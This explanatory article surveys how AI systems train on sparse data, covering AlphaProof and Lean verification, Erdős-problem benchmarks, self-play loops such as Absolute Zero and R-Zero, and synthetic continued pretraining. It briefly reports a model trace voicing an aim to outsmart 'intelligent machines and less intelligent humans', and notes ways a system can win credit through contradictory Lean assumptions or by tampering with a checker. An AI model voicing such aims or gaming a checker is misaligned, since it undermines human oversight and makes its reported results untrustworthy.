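Hubert and colleagues built a translator to turn ordinary-language problems into Lean statements. Experts wrote Lean versions of about 2,500 problems, with detailed reasoning for about 50 of them. The team fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model on this material and then improved it with a small self-improvement loop. The translator attempted problems that already had a trusted Lean version, and a low-compute version of AlphaProof tried to prove the new translation equivalent to the trusted one. Successful translations became training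 examples, which expanded the set from about 7,000 to 70,000. The translator then turned roughly a million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, with several versions of each problem.

Many of those statements were probably mistranslations. In a test on 50 Olympiad problems, the final translator translated 60% correctly on its first attempt. But mistakes did little harm in training, because a mistranslated problem is still a mathematical statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and Lean can check the result without reference to the original problem.

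AlphaProof combines a 3-billion-parameter network with a search program. The network reads Lean's display of what remains to prove, suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. The search program tries the suggestions in Lean and focuses mostly on the branches that look closest to a proof. If a tactic splits the goal into several parts, the search must prove all of them, and it prioritizes the one that looks hardest.

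In training, AlphaProof picked a statement and randomly chose whether to try to prove or disprove it. If Lean accepted the result, AlphaProof trained on the steps that led to it. Failed attempts were discarded. A scheduler favoured new problems and those that AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and gave a problem more search after each failure. A tenth of each training batch still came from the human proofs in Mathlib.

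This stage used about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days. Translation used another 100,000 TPU-days, while training on the human proofs had used about 10.

Training seems to have expanded the range of problems the network could solve, not just amplified its existing abilities. The final network solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 search steps per problem, a level that earlier versions did not reach even with far more search. This is weaker evidence than a full pass@k comparison, since the earlier versions might have found some of the same proofs with a still longer search.

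### Practising for a single problem

AlphaProof's main training loop discards failed attempts, so the system learns nothing from a problem it can't solve, however often it tries. Such a problem is an extreme case of sparse data, with no worked solution to imitate and no partial credit.

Hubert and colleagues dealt with this by having AlphaProof practise on variants of the problem, a method they call test-time reinforcement learning. If the target is an inequality that should hold for any three numbers, variants might set one number to zero, assume two are equal, weaken the bound, or state an intermediate result that could help prove the full inequality. Some of these will be easy enough to solve straight away.

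To generate the variants, the team gave Gemini examples from 791 problem-variant pairs. A separate program made mechanical changes, such as altering an assumption. The team then generated more variants from the most promising ones, such as those whose text was closest to the target, for up to 15 rounds. This produced hundreds of thousands of distinct variants for each target.

A copy of AlphaProof then trained on the target and its variants, using the same loop as before. By proving easier variants, it learned techniques that helped with harder ones, and sometimes eventually with the target. Training stopped once it solved the target. AlphaProof thus built a curriculum for a problem with no data of its own. This was possible because Lean can check a proof of any variant, including variants nobody had considered before. In most other fields, a system would have no answers to check its attempts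 at new variants against.

The table compares practice with ordinary search on 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and 189 from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The IMO set excludes geometry.

| Average compute per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
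| Practice on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Practice on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The longest practice runs used a thousand times as much compute as the longest searches. At an assumed price of $2 per TPU-hour, the search would cost $24 per problem and the practice $24,000.

Some of the gain might have come from the extra compute alone. Increasing search from 2 minutes to 12 hours, a factor of 360, added 10.5 percentage points on the IMO problems. If gains continued at the same rate, a further 1,000-fold increase in search would add about 12 points, compared with the 15 that practice added. On the Putnam problems, the corresponding figures are 13 and 17. The gains from search might well level off before then, and Hubert and colleagues say that the system often solved problems with practice that it could not solve with more search. But the totals don't show how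 much better practice is than search with the same amount of compute.

Practice also worked much better in some subjects than in others. With practice, AlphaProof solved 76% of the IMO number theory problems and 73% of the algebra problems, but only 20% of the problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. The translator was also worst at combinatorics, so AlphaProof may have had fewer good combinatorics problems to train on.

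An extension of Kimina-Prover, another system for Lean, also trains on individual problems at test time, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026).

### The 2024 Olympiad

DeepMind froze AlphaProof's main training before the 2024 IMO, so the problems were new to it. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of them, each after two to three days of training on variants of that problem. One was the hardest problem of the competition, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaProof failed to solve either of the two combinatorics problems.

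Some problems required an answer as well as a proof, such as finding every function with a certain property. Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers for each, and AlphaProof tried to refute them in searches of up to ten minutes. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers on one problem and 98% on another, but only 7% on the hardest.

AlphaGeometry 2, an improved version of AlphaGeometry, solved the geometry problem. It and AlphaProof together scored 28 points out of 42, equivalent to a silver medal and one point short of gold, though they had far more time than human contestants. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked AlphaProof's three solutions under the official rules and gave them all full marks.

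### Problems that nobody had solved

Erdős left hundreds of questions that, unlike olympiad problems, had no known solutions. By 2026, AI systems had begun to answer some of them. To measure this ability, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) collects 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

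Five AI models each had one attempt to prove or disprove every conjecture in Lean, without human help and with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups. Finding those five solutions cost over $220,000 in computing across all attempts, including 172 failed attempts at other conjectures.

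One of the three was a question Erdős first asked in 1931, about sets of *n* whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on have this property, and Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture in two of four attempts.

Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean, confirmed that each of these proofs established exactly the given statement, used only Lean's three standard axioms and passed the kernel when run again from scratch. The models worked on isolated machines, so they couldn't tamper with the checker.

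The results show that a trained model with a proof checker can go beyond recorded solutions. They are weaker evidence about bootstrapping, because the models' weights did not change during an attempt. A model could learn from Lean's error messages only through its context, whereas AlphaProof retrained itself on each target. The results also do not show how much of Astra's skill came from earlier training on its own proofs.

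On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and that most results followed one fixed procedure that used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. By October 29, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, many of them by this release. Epoch lists the solutions from the release separately from those produced in its own runs.

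The OpenAI release is much less thoroughly checked. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Anyone can rerun those proofs, but human readers have to check the rest. Retraction Watch reported that, within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit. Lean's kernel would have rejected an argument that depended on a wrong sign.

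Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. An advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study helped OpenAI plan the release, but Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the group does not regard its involvement as validation. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one agent given one prompt, but outsiders can't confirm this. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, treats such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

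OpenAI made its best-known claim a month earlier. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution to a roughly 90-year-old question about fluid motion, with a Lean version. According to Mediafax, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards a million-dollar prize for the problem, called it "apparently" solved but said the proof still needed analysis and checking.

### What people still supplied

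AlphaProof needed few human proofs but a lot of other human work. People had chosen Lean's axioms and written Mathlib, which contains the definitions, theorems and tactics that AlphaProof uses. DeepMind's researchers added about 100 elementary theorems and some new tactics. People had also written the million original problems. A program could generate random statements with far less effort, but most would be trivial or pointless, and it would have no way to identify the ones worth proving. The Gemini model that translated problems and generated variants had been trained on an enormous amount of human text.

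Gaps in the Mathlib library create a long tail within formal mathematics. Mathlib lacked concepts such as incircles, which made many geometry problems impractical to state, so AlphaProof couldn't attempt the 2024 geometry problem. Hubert and colleagues also note that competition problems use a fixed stock of concepts, while research often requires new ones. Practicing on variants of a problem can lead to a proof, but it doesn't by itself supply a missing definition.

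Lean also cannot check whether a correct proof, or its main idea, is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had actually found existing papers that Bloom had missed. Experts who examined ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026 told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used earlier ideas without proper citation.

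### Proving the wrong statement

Lean's kernel checks every step of a proof, but it doesn't check whether the theorem correctly translates the original problem. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) is therefore right only about the steps when it claims that this checking completely eliminates hallucinations in AlphaProof's output. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, for example, it stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A translator who overlooks this can turn a difficult problem into an easy or false one, and Lean will check the proof without warning.

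Even established test sets contain such mistakes. Hubert and colleagues had to correct miniF2F, a widely used set of school competition problems in Lean, because some of its statements were false and others had contradictory assumptions. Contradictory assumptions are especially harmful because any statement can be proved from them, so a system can get credit for a proof by finding the contradiction without solving the intended problem.

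Translating an open problem into Lean can also force a choice between several meanings. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which another team's AI agent worked through 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems and settled nine. The nine statements covered seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved. In one of the others, the answer depended on what Erdős meant by "density". The agent disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under a second, and a third version remains open.

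A faulty translation therefore matters much more in a claimed result than in training. AlphaProof's scheduler soon moves on from a trivially true statement, wasting little computation. If the same statement appears in an announcement, readers may believe that a famous problem has been solved. An expert can guard against this by comparing the Lean statement with the original question, which is usually much quicker than checking the whole proof. Bloom did this for the 18 statements in the Erdős benchmark that an AI system had translated, and Epoch was still seeking further expert review when it announced the benchmark. Writing a correct statement can also be hard. DeepMind's experts failed to produce one on the first day for one of the 2024 Olympiad's combinatorics problems.

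## Models that set their own problems

AlphaProof needed few human proofs, but its training started from about a million problems that people had written. Since 2025, several groups have built self-improvement loops in which a language model both writes and solves the problems. These loops still need a source of correct answers. Some run a program to get them, and others take a vote among the model's own attempts.

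### Absolute Zero and the program run

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues made problems out of short Python programs. Each problem starts as a program, an input, and the output the program produces from it. For example, a program might reverse a list and then drop the first item, which turns [1, 2, 3] into [2, 1]. Hiding the program, the input or the output makes a puzzle.

In a deduction task, the model receives a program and an input and predicts the output. In an abduction task, it receives the program and the output and proposes an input, and any input that produces that output counts as correct. In an induction task, it receives several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes a program to match. Python then runs that program on further examples, so a program that only lists the given answers fails.

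The same model proposes the tasks and solves them. To propose a task, it reads a few earlier triplets, each consisting of a program, an input and an output, along with an instruction to write something different. It then writes a new program and input, and Python runs the program to find the output. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs. The researchers started the process with one triplet, whose program returns its input unchanged.

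Reinforcement learning trains the model in both roles. As solver, it earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted one. The proposer's reward depends on *s*, the share of the solver's attempts at a task that succeed:

reward = 0 if *s* = 0 or *s* = 1, and 1 − *s* otherwise

The proposer gets no reward for a task that the solver always or never gets right, because the solver can't learn from it. The reward is highest for the hardest tasks that the solver manages at least once, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. A task solved once in ten attempts gets 0.9, and one solved five times gets 0.5. The formula also doesn't distinguish difficulty from luck. If a program returns "yes" or "no" after a long, pointless calculation, the solver will be right about half the time by guessing, and the proposer will still get about 0.5.

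The table gives average scores on standard programming and maths tests before and after this training. Qwen and Llama are open model families from Alibaba and Meta, and the Coder versions of Qwen had extra training on code.

| Starting model | Programming | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
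| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |

Maths improved more than programming, although the model had practised only on code. Among the Coder models, larger ones gained more.

These results suggest that self-set problems came close to replacing thousands of human ones. The best earlier model in the comparison, Open-Reasoner-Zero, started from the ordinary Qwen2.5 7B and trained on 57,000 problems that people had selected. From the same starting point, Absolute Zero reached 46.8, which was 1.8 points lower. On Llama, too, a method using human problems did slightly better, at 20.5 against 19.2. The 7B Coder's 50.4 was 1.8 points above Open-Reasoner-Zero, but it had a different starting point.

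Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, using the ordinary 7B model. Training only on deduction tasks lowered the overall score by 3.5 points, and hiding the earlier triplets from the proposer lowered it by 3.0. Leaving the proposer untrained lowered it by only 1.4. In this test at least, the variety of tasks mattered more than learning to set their difficulty.

"Zero data" describes only this stage of training, since the starting models had already learned from large amounts of human text and code. The method is also limited to programs that always give the same output for the same input. Zhao and colleagues raise a safety concern as well, because in one reasoning trace the Llama version described an aim of outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They conclude that this kind of self-training still needs human oversight.

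### R-Zero and the majority vote

Programs can't compute the answers to most questions. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a vote instead of running a program. It makes two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes maths questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times, and training treats the most common answer as correct.

If *p* is the share of attempts that match the majority answer, the Challenger's reward is

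1 − 2|*p* − ½|

which is highest when half the attempts agree. A penalty reduces the reward for questions that resemble others in the same batch. In each round the trained Challenger writes 8,000 questions, a filter keeps those on which three to seven of the ten attempts agree, and the Solver trains towards the majority answers.

A majority vote among a model's own answers adds no outside signal, but it can still make the model more reliable. Suppose a model gives one of two answers to a question and picks the right one 60% of the time. The majority of 11 attempts is then right about 75% of the time, so training the model towards the majority answer improves its single attempts. If the model picks the right answer only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong about 75% of the time, and the same training makes the model worse.

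Three rounds of the loop raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average maths score from 42.58 to 49.07, with 5.48 of the 6.49 points gained in the first round. An 8-billion-parameter model gained 5.51 points, 4.21 of them in the first round, according to the project page for *R-Zero*. When the researchers then trained the models on human-labelled problems, the smaller model scored up to 2.35 points more than with the human labels alone, and the larger one up to 3.69 points more.

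Meanwhile, the labels got worse. Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each round and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. By that standard, the majority answer was right for 79% of the first round's questions, 69% of the second's and 63% of the third's. GPT-4o makes mistakes, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the questions were clearly getting harder, since the Solver from round one answered 59% of the first set correctly and 47% of the third.

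Scores eventually fell for every model size. These are the average maths scores:

| Model size | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Larger models started to decline later, but the 4-billion-parameter model still lost about two fifths of its gain in the fourth round. Huang and colleagues also note that the method depends on questions with one definite answer, so it doesn't suit creative writing or conversation. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a third role, a judge that develops alongside the other two, but if the judge also learns without outside data, it has the same weakness as the vote.

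### Why the loops stall

Many of the questions have no right answer at all, so wrong labels are only part of the problem. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) sampled 200 questions from each of five R-Zero rounds and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judge whether they were valid. The valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. The researchers then trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on two matched sets of questions, one unchanged and one with the faulty questions repaired. The two versions did about equally well at first, but the one trained on repaired questions finished at 49.91 and the other at 46.54.

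R-Zero's reward helps explain the decline. An ambiguous question splits the Solver's answers just as a hard one does, so the Challenger gets the same reward for either. Writing a flawed question is probably easier than writing a hard, sound one. The filter then discards questions on which the Solver's answers mostly agree, and according to *Questioning the Questions*, this raises the share of invalid questions in the training data. Absolute Zero largely avoids the problem because any program that runs has an output, however odd the program is.

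Repetition is another cause. When Huang and colleagues removed the penalty for similar questions, the maths average dropped from 49.07 to 45.76. But that penalty compares questions only within a batch, so a question can return in the next one. It also measures similarity by shared runs of words, so a familiar puzzle with new names and numbers may not count as similar. *Questioning the Questions* documents repeated questions in R-Zero's fifth round despite the penalty. As in model collapse, the rarer kinds of question can disappear when training keeps reinforcing whatever earned a reward last time.

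In R-Zero, even a sound, original question provides no training signal if every attempt at it earns the same reward, because the training method works by comparing those attempts with one another. As a model improves, this happens with more of the questions it can easily think of.

One remedy is to aim practice at known weaknesses. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes DiagEvo, a loop that records diagnosed causes of the solver's mistakes and uses them to guide new questions. Without this guidance, the average maths score peaked at 69.5% in round three and fell to 68.0% by round seven. With it, the score peaked at 72.3% in round five and then fell to 71.4%.

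The same experiments provide a better check on the labels because people had verified the reference answers. In the unguided loop, the majority answer's accuracy fell from 83% in round one to 65% in round five, close to the decline Huang and colleagues measured with GPT-4o. Training with the memory raised the round-five figure to 72%, and *Learning What to Practice* reports that a confidence filter added another 3 points.

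Some groups have changed the reward or the starting material instead. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) also rewards questions on which several variants of the solver disagree. This could expose errors that a single solver makes consistently, although an ambiguous question may cause disagreement among several solvers as easily as among one solver's answers. R-Few, the system in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), gives the Challenger a few human-written examples to work from, which provide a small outside signal. It then selects questions of medium difficulty from both the human-written and machine-written pools.

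Not every loop has stalled within the rounds tested. *MM-Zero* (2026) applies the idea to models that read images. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on visual maths rose from 50.7% to 54.1% in three rounds, and the model's average reached 56.6% after five. That is encouraging, but DiagEvo was also still improving at round five.

### Practice from a list of topics

*On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) drops the reward. The model receives only the name of a topic, such as "Abstract Algebra", and writes a question with reasoning and a proposed answer. Two filters then determine which of these examples are kept.

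The first filter tests whether the question is well posed. The model answers the question again without seeing the earlier reasoning, then answers a paraphrase, and both answers must match the proposed one. The second filter discards questions the model already answers the same way on every attempt. The remaining questions have a fairly stable answer that the model doesn't yet reach reliably.

Training uses two versions of the model, a student and a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's. The student answers the question without help. The teacher, with the proposed answer and reasoning in its prompt, then goes through the student's answer and gives its own probabilities for each next word. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This provides feedback on every word, whereas R-Zero gives one score per answer. Sick and colleagues argue that it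 also limits the harm from a wrong proposed answer or faulty reasoning, because the teacher combines them with its own knowledge, and because the proposed answer is never a direct training target.

The accuracy of Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, rose by 10.2 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Scores also rose on tests of school maths, graduate-level science and common sense. A version of the method for images used unlabelled images to raise accuracy by 6.9 points on VQAv2, a test of questions about pictures.

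These gains are larger than R-Zero's, but the models and tests differ too much for a direct comparison. People still chose the topics, using existing category labels where they could, such as "Abstract Algebra", which is one of MMLU's subject headings. A list of headings contains very little data, but it directs practice towards what the test covers.

The filters check whether the model's answers are consistent, not whether they are true. If the model always gives the same wrong founding year for a school, the question passes the first filter and fails the second, so training neither corrects nor strengthens the error. If the model gives the wrong year most of the time, the question can pass both filters, and the teacher is then given the wrong year as the correct answer. Sick and colleagues describe the result as amplifying "rich latent capabilities", which leaves open whether such a loop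 can do more than that.

### Do these loops teach anything new?

The scores so far measure the accuracy of individual answers, so they can't separate amplification from expansion. Researchers do that by comparing pass@k before and after training. The best-known comparison is in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), several of whom had also worked on Absolute Zero. They tested models that had learned by RLVR on human-written problems, so the correct answers were reliable.

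On every maths test, the trained models did better than the base models when each had one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. During training, the score for one attempt rose while the score for 256 attempts fell.

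Suppose, for example, that a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises A to 80% but lowers B to 0.1%. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6% to 40%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model has only a 23% chance of solving B.

The model gets worse at B because it rarely solves B during training. With ten attempts per problem, a batch includes a correct solution to A 65% of the time and to B only 18% of the time. Updates that favour A can then overwrite what the model knew about B, much as common facts overwrite rare ones in pretraining.

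A base model given hundreds of attempts might guess a final answer without valid reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the hardest questions it had answered correctly. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such questions in a set of school maths problems, and for five of six in a harder competition set. They also found that the base models already assigned reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. Distillation, in which a model learns from the output of a stronger one, did expand the range of problems a model could solve.

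Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, reply that the usual training stops too soon. Reinforcement learning often penalizes a model for departing from a reference model, normally its own starting version. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), this penalty eventually outweighs the reward, so progress stalls after a few hundred steps. ProRL periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model in training, which lets the model move further from its starting point. It also uses a wide variety of tasks.

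With this method, the trained models beat their base models across a wide range of *k*. They also solved some problems that the base models did not solve in any of the attempts tested. The improvement was strongly related to the base model's initial performance on a task and to the length of training. NVIDIA, which developed the method, reports further gains in both pass@1 and pass@k from a second version.

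Other work supports parts of this explanation. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), continuing one run without changes caused performance on programming problems to drop sharply, and resetting the reference model restored stable progress. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) argues that the standard form of the penalty limits a model to what its reference model can already reach, and proposes a different form. If that's right, the ceiling that Yue and colleagues found results partly from the training recipe.

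Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, tested a loop closer to the ones in this section. The tasks came from a small language for editing text, similar to the spreadsheet feature that fills in a column after a few examples. A program can easily generate tasks by applying random editing steps to names, dates or email addresses. Recovering the steps from two examples is hard, but an interpreter can check any attempt exactly. Without help from a larger model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model made eight attempts per task, then trained on the programs it had written that also worked on hidden examples.

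In one run, self-training raised the share of easy tasks with at least one correct program among eight attempts by 6.4 percentage points after the first retraining and 2.3 after the second. Across four independent training runs, the gains slowed as the room for improvement shrank. In every run, the trained model beat its base model when each had eight attempts per task (pass@8) but lost to it when each had 64 (pass@64). Bad labels can't explain this result, because the interpreter never accepts a wrong program.

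Strozzi also questions how anyone could show that a base model can't solve a problem. With more attempts, the base model solved some types of task that had seemed impossible for it. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has an 88% chance of failing 128 times in a row, so a score of zero may only mean that the model had too few attempts.

This weakens some of the evidence for expansion, but it doesn't refute ProRL. Strozzi ran a few rounds of fine-tuning on one small model, whereas ProRL uses thousands of steps of reinforcement learning with resets. Strozzi's four runs, by a single author, are also only indicative. As Strozzi acknowledges, ProRL includes results on colouring problems with larger graphs than those in its training, and these are hard to dismiss as a sampling accident. The evidence so far suggests that short training mostly amplifies abilities a model already has,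 and that long training on varied, exactly checked tasks can sometimes expand them. However, ProRL's developers supplied the tasks, so its success doesn't show that a model can expand its abilities on problems it sets itself.

### Which rare skills practice can reach

Amplification can still be very useful. Suppose a model writes a working program in a little-used programming language once in fifty attempts. Someone who asks for a program usually gets one answer, so theirs probably won't work. If practice raises the success rate to 80%, it probably will, and it doesn't matter much whether researchers call the improvement amplification or expansion.

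Whether practice can strengthen a rare skill depends on the verifier. When a program run checks the answers, one success in ten attempts is enough to learn from, and a model with a 2% success rate will get at least one for about 18% of tasks. R-Zero's vote accepts the right answer only if it is the most common one and appears at least three times in ten. At a 2% success rate, it appears that often for fewer than one question in a thousand. The most common answer will nearly always be wrong or too infrequent to pass the filter, so training on the vote tends to suppress rare skills that training on program-checked answers could strengthen.

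The problems a model sets also have to include the rare kind. If one in 10,000 of the questions that R-Zero's Challenger writes is of that kind, a round of 8,000 questions has about a 45% chance of including none. Naming the topic in the prompt, as Sick and colleagues do, is an easy solution when someone knows which topic is missing. Otherwise, the model mostly practises the kinds of question it already writes often, and a rare skill can fade even while average scores rise.

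Practice of this kind can't supply facts that the model never learned. A model could generate plausible exercises on the discontinued knitting machine and answer them consistently, but the answers would still be guesses. Distillation helps only if a stronger model has already learned about the machine. Otherwise the model needs an outside source, and for many rare subjects the only written sources are a manual or a few articles.

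## Learning from a small set of documents

A company manual or specialist archive may state each fact only once or twice. A capable model can use such a document when it is in the prompt, but learns very little from training directly on its pages. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) points out that models need hundreds or thousands of varied statements of a fact to learn it.

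A model trained repeatedly on the same pages tends to learn the wording instead of the fact. For example, a model trained on the sentence "the red lever is the tension release" may still fail to answer the question "which part is the tension release?" Researchers call this the reversal curse. The problem is smaller for common subjects such as linear algebra, because textbooks, lecture notes, forum answers and code all present the same ideas differently. Synthetic continued pretraining tries to create similar variety for a rare subject. A language model expands the few documents into a much larger collection of text, and a model then continues its pretraining on that collection.

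### EntiGraph

In EntiGraph, a method from Yang and colleagues, a language model first reads a document and lists its main entities, such as people, places and concepts. Then, for each pair and triplet of entities, it rereads the document and writes a new text about how they are related. Finally, the model meant to learn the material trains on all these new texts by ordinary next-word prediction.

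The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of entities. A manual with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 triplets, so a few pages can yield thousands of texts. If the manual explains the tension dial in a single sentence, that explanation can appear in texts about the dial and the yarn, the dial and the carriage, and so on.

Yang and colleagues tested EntiGraph on 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens. Developers who adapt models to fields such as medicine or law usually have at least 10,000 times as much text. EntiGraph used GPT-4 Turbo to generate 455 million tokens of synthetic text from the collection, 350 times its original size. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on two passes through the synthetic text, with some general web text mixed in. They then tested it on 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions about the original documents.

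| Model | Access to the documents when answering | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 39.5% |
| Llama 3 8B after EntiGraph | None | 56.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Retrieval | 60.4% |
| Llama 3 8B after EntiGraph | Retrieval | 62.6% |
| GPT-4 | None | 51.3% |
| GPT-4 | The right document in the prompt | 86.1% |

EntiGraph improved the model's score by 80% as much as retrieval did, without access to the documents during the test. Training on the original documents alone left the model slightly worse than before. GPT-4 wrote the training text but scored only 51.3%, lower than the small model, so the small model can't have been learning only what GPT-4 already knew about these works.

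Each doubling of the amount of synthetic text raised accuracy by about the same number of points. Simple paraphrase did much worse. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the articles repeatedly with three fixed prompts, and stopped at 38 million tokens because the results were clearly falling behind. Paraphrases usually keep the original's order and the connections it makes, so adding more of them eventually helps little.

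A much stronger model wrote the text, so the experiment was not yet bootstrapping, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Work in 2025 and 2026 has tested whether a model can write its own text.

### SEAL: learning to write better notes

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, a system in which a model learns through reinforcement learning to write notes that it can then learn from. The paper compares this to a student rewriting lecture notes before an exam, which often helps them remember more than rereading would.

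The model reads a short Wikipedia passage and writes notes listing its implications. A temporary copy of the model trains on the passage and the notes, then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The copy's score is the reward for the notes. In each round, the model writes five sets of notes for each of 50 passages, and the system tests every set three times. It keeps the best set for each passage and trains the model to write similar notes.

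Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds with Qwen2.5-7B, then tested it on new passages. The model learned these either one at a time, starting fresh for each, or 200 together. The table shows how many questions it answered correctly without access to the passages.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the untrained model's notes | 39.7% | 41.0% |
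| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and SEAL's notes | 47.0% | 43.8% |

On single passages, the 0.7-point lead over GPT-4.1's notes is too small to mean much with 974 questions. The gain over the model's own earlier notes is clearer. This is bootstrapping, but it also depends on outside information. The passages supply the facts, and questions and answers written by people are used to test which notes worked. Few specialist archives come with such questions. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its prompt, but they did not test this.

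The training takes a lot of computation. Checking one set of notes means training and testing a copy of the model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round needs 750 of these trials, or about six hours on two H100s, Nvidia chips for data centres. Once the model has learned to write good notes, it can write them for new passages without repeating the trials.

A better prompt improved accuracy more than the two rounds of training did. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the untrained model to rewrite the passage in a few different ways, accuracy on single passages was 49.4%, above the 47.0% that SEAL reached with lists of implications. Reinforcement learning with the rewriting prompt then raised accuracy to 55.6%. So the training does help, but a comparison that uses only one prompt can overstate its importance. The rewriting result is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that paraphrases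 stop helping when a model produces a great many of them, because SEAL needed only a few.

### Seven fixed prompts

In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) pursued this point by dropping both the reinforcement learning and the list of entities. They wrote seven prompts based on research into how people learn. A model uses these prompts to produce a source text's key concepts, a mind map, its implications, difficult questions with answers, a case study, a discussion between two readers, and a teacher's explanation. The model applies each prompt repeatedly until it has generated enough text.

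At the largest scale tested, this method matched or beat EntiGraph, SEAL and several others on three sets of questions, with the same amount of training text. In the test on 200 Wikipedia passages, Qwen2.5-7B again wrote its own training material. With five texts per passage, as in SEAL, the model answered 58.2% of questions correctly, and with 27 it answered 70.7%. The 58.2% is well above the 43.8% that Zweiger and colleagues reported, so other details of the training evidently matter too. The largest run used 3,200 texts per passage, which together were about 4,000 times the size of the source.

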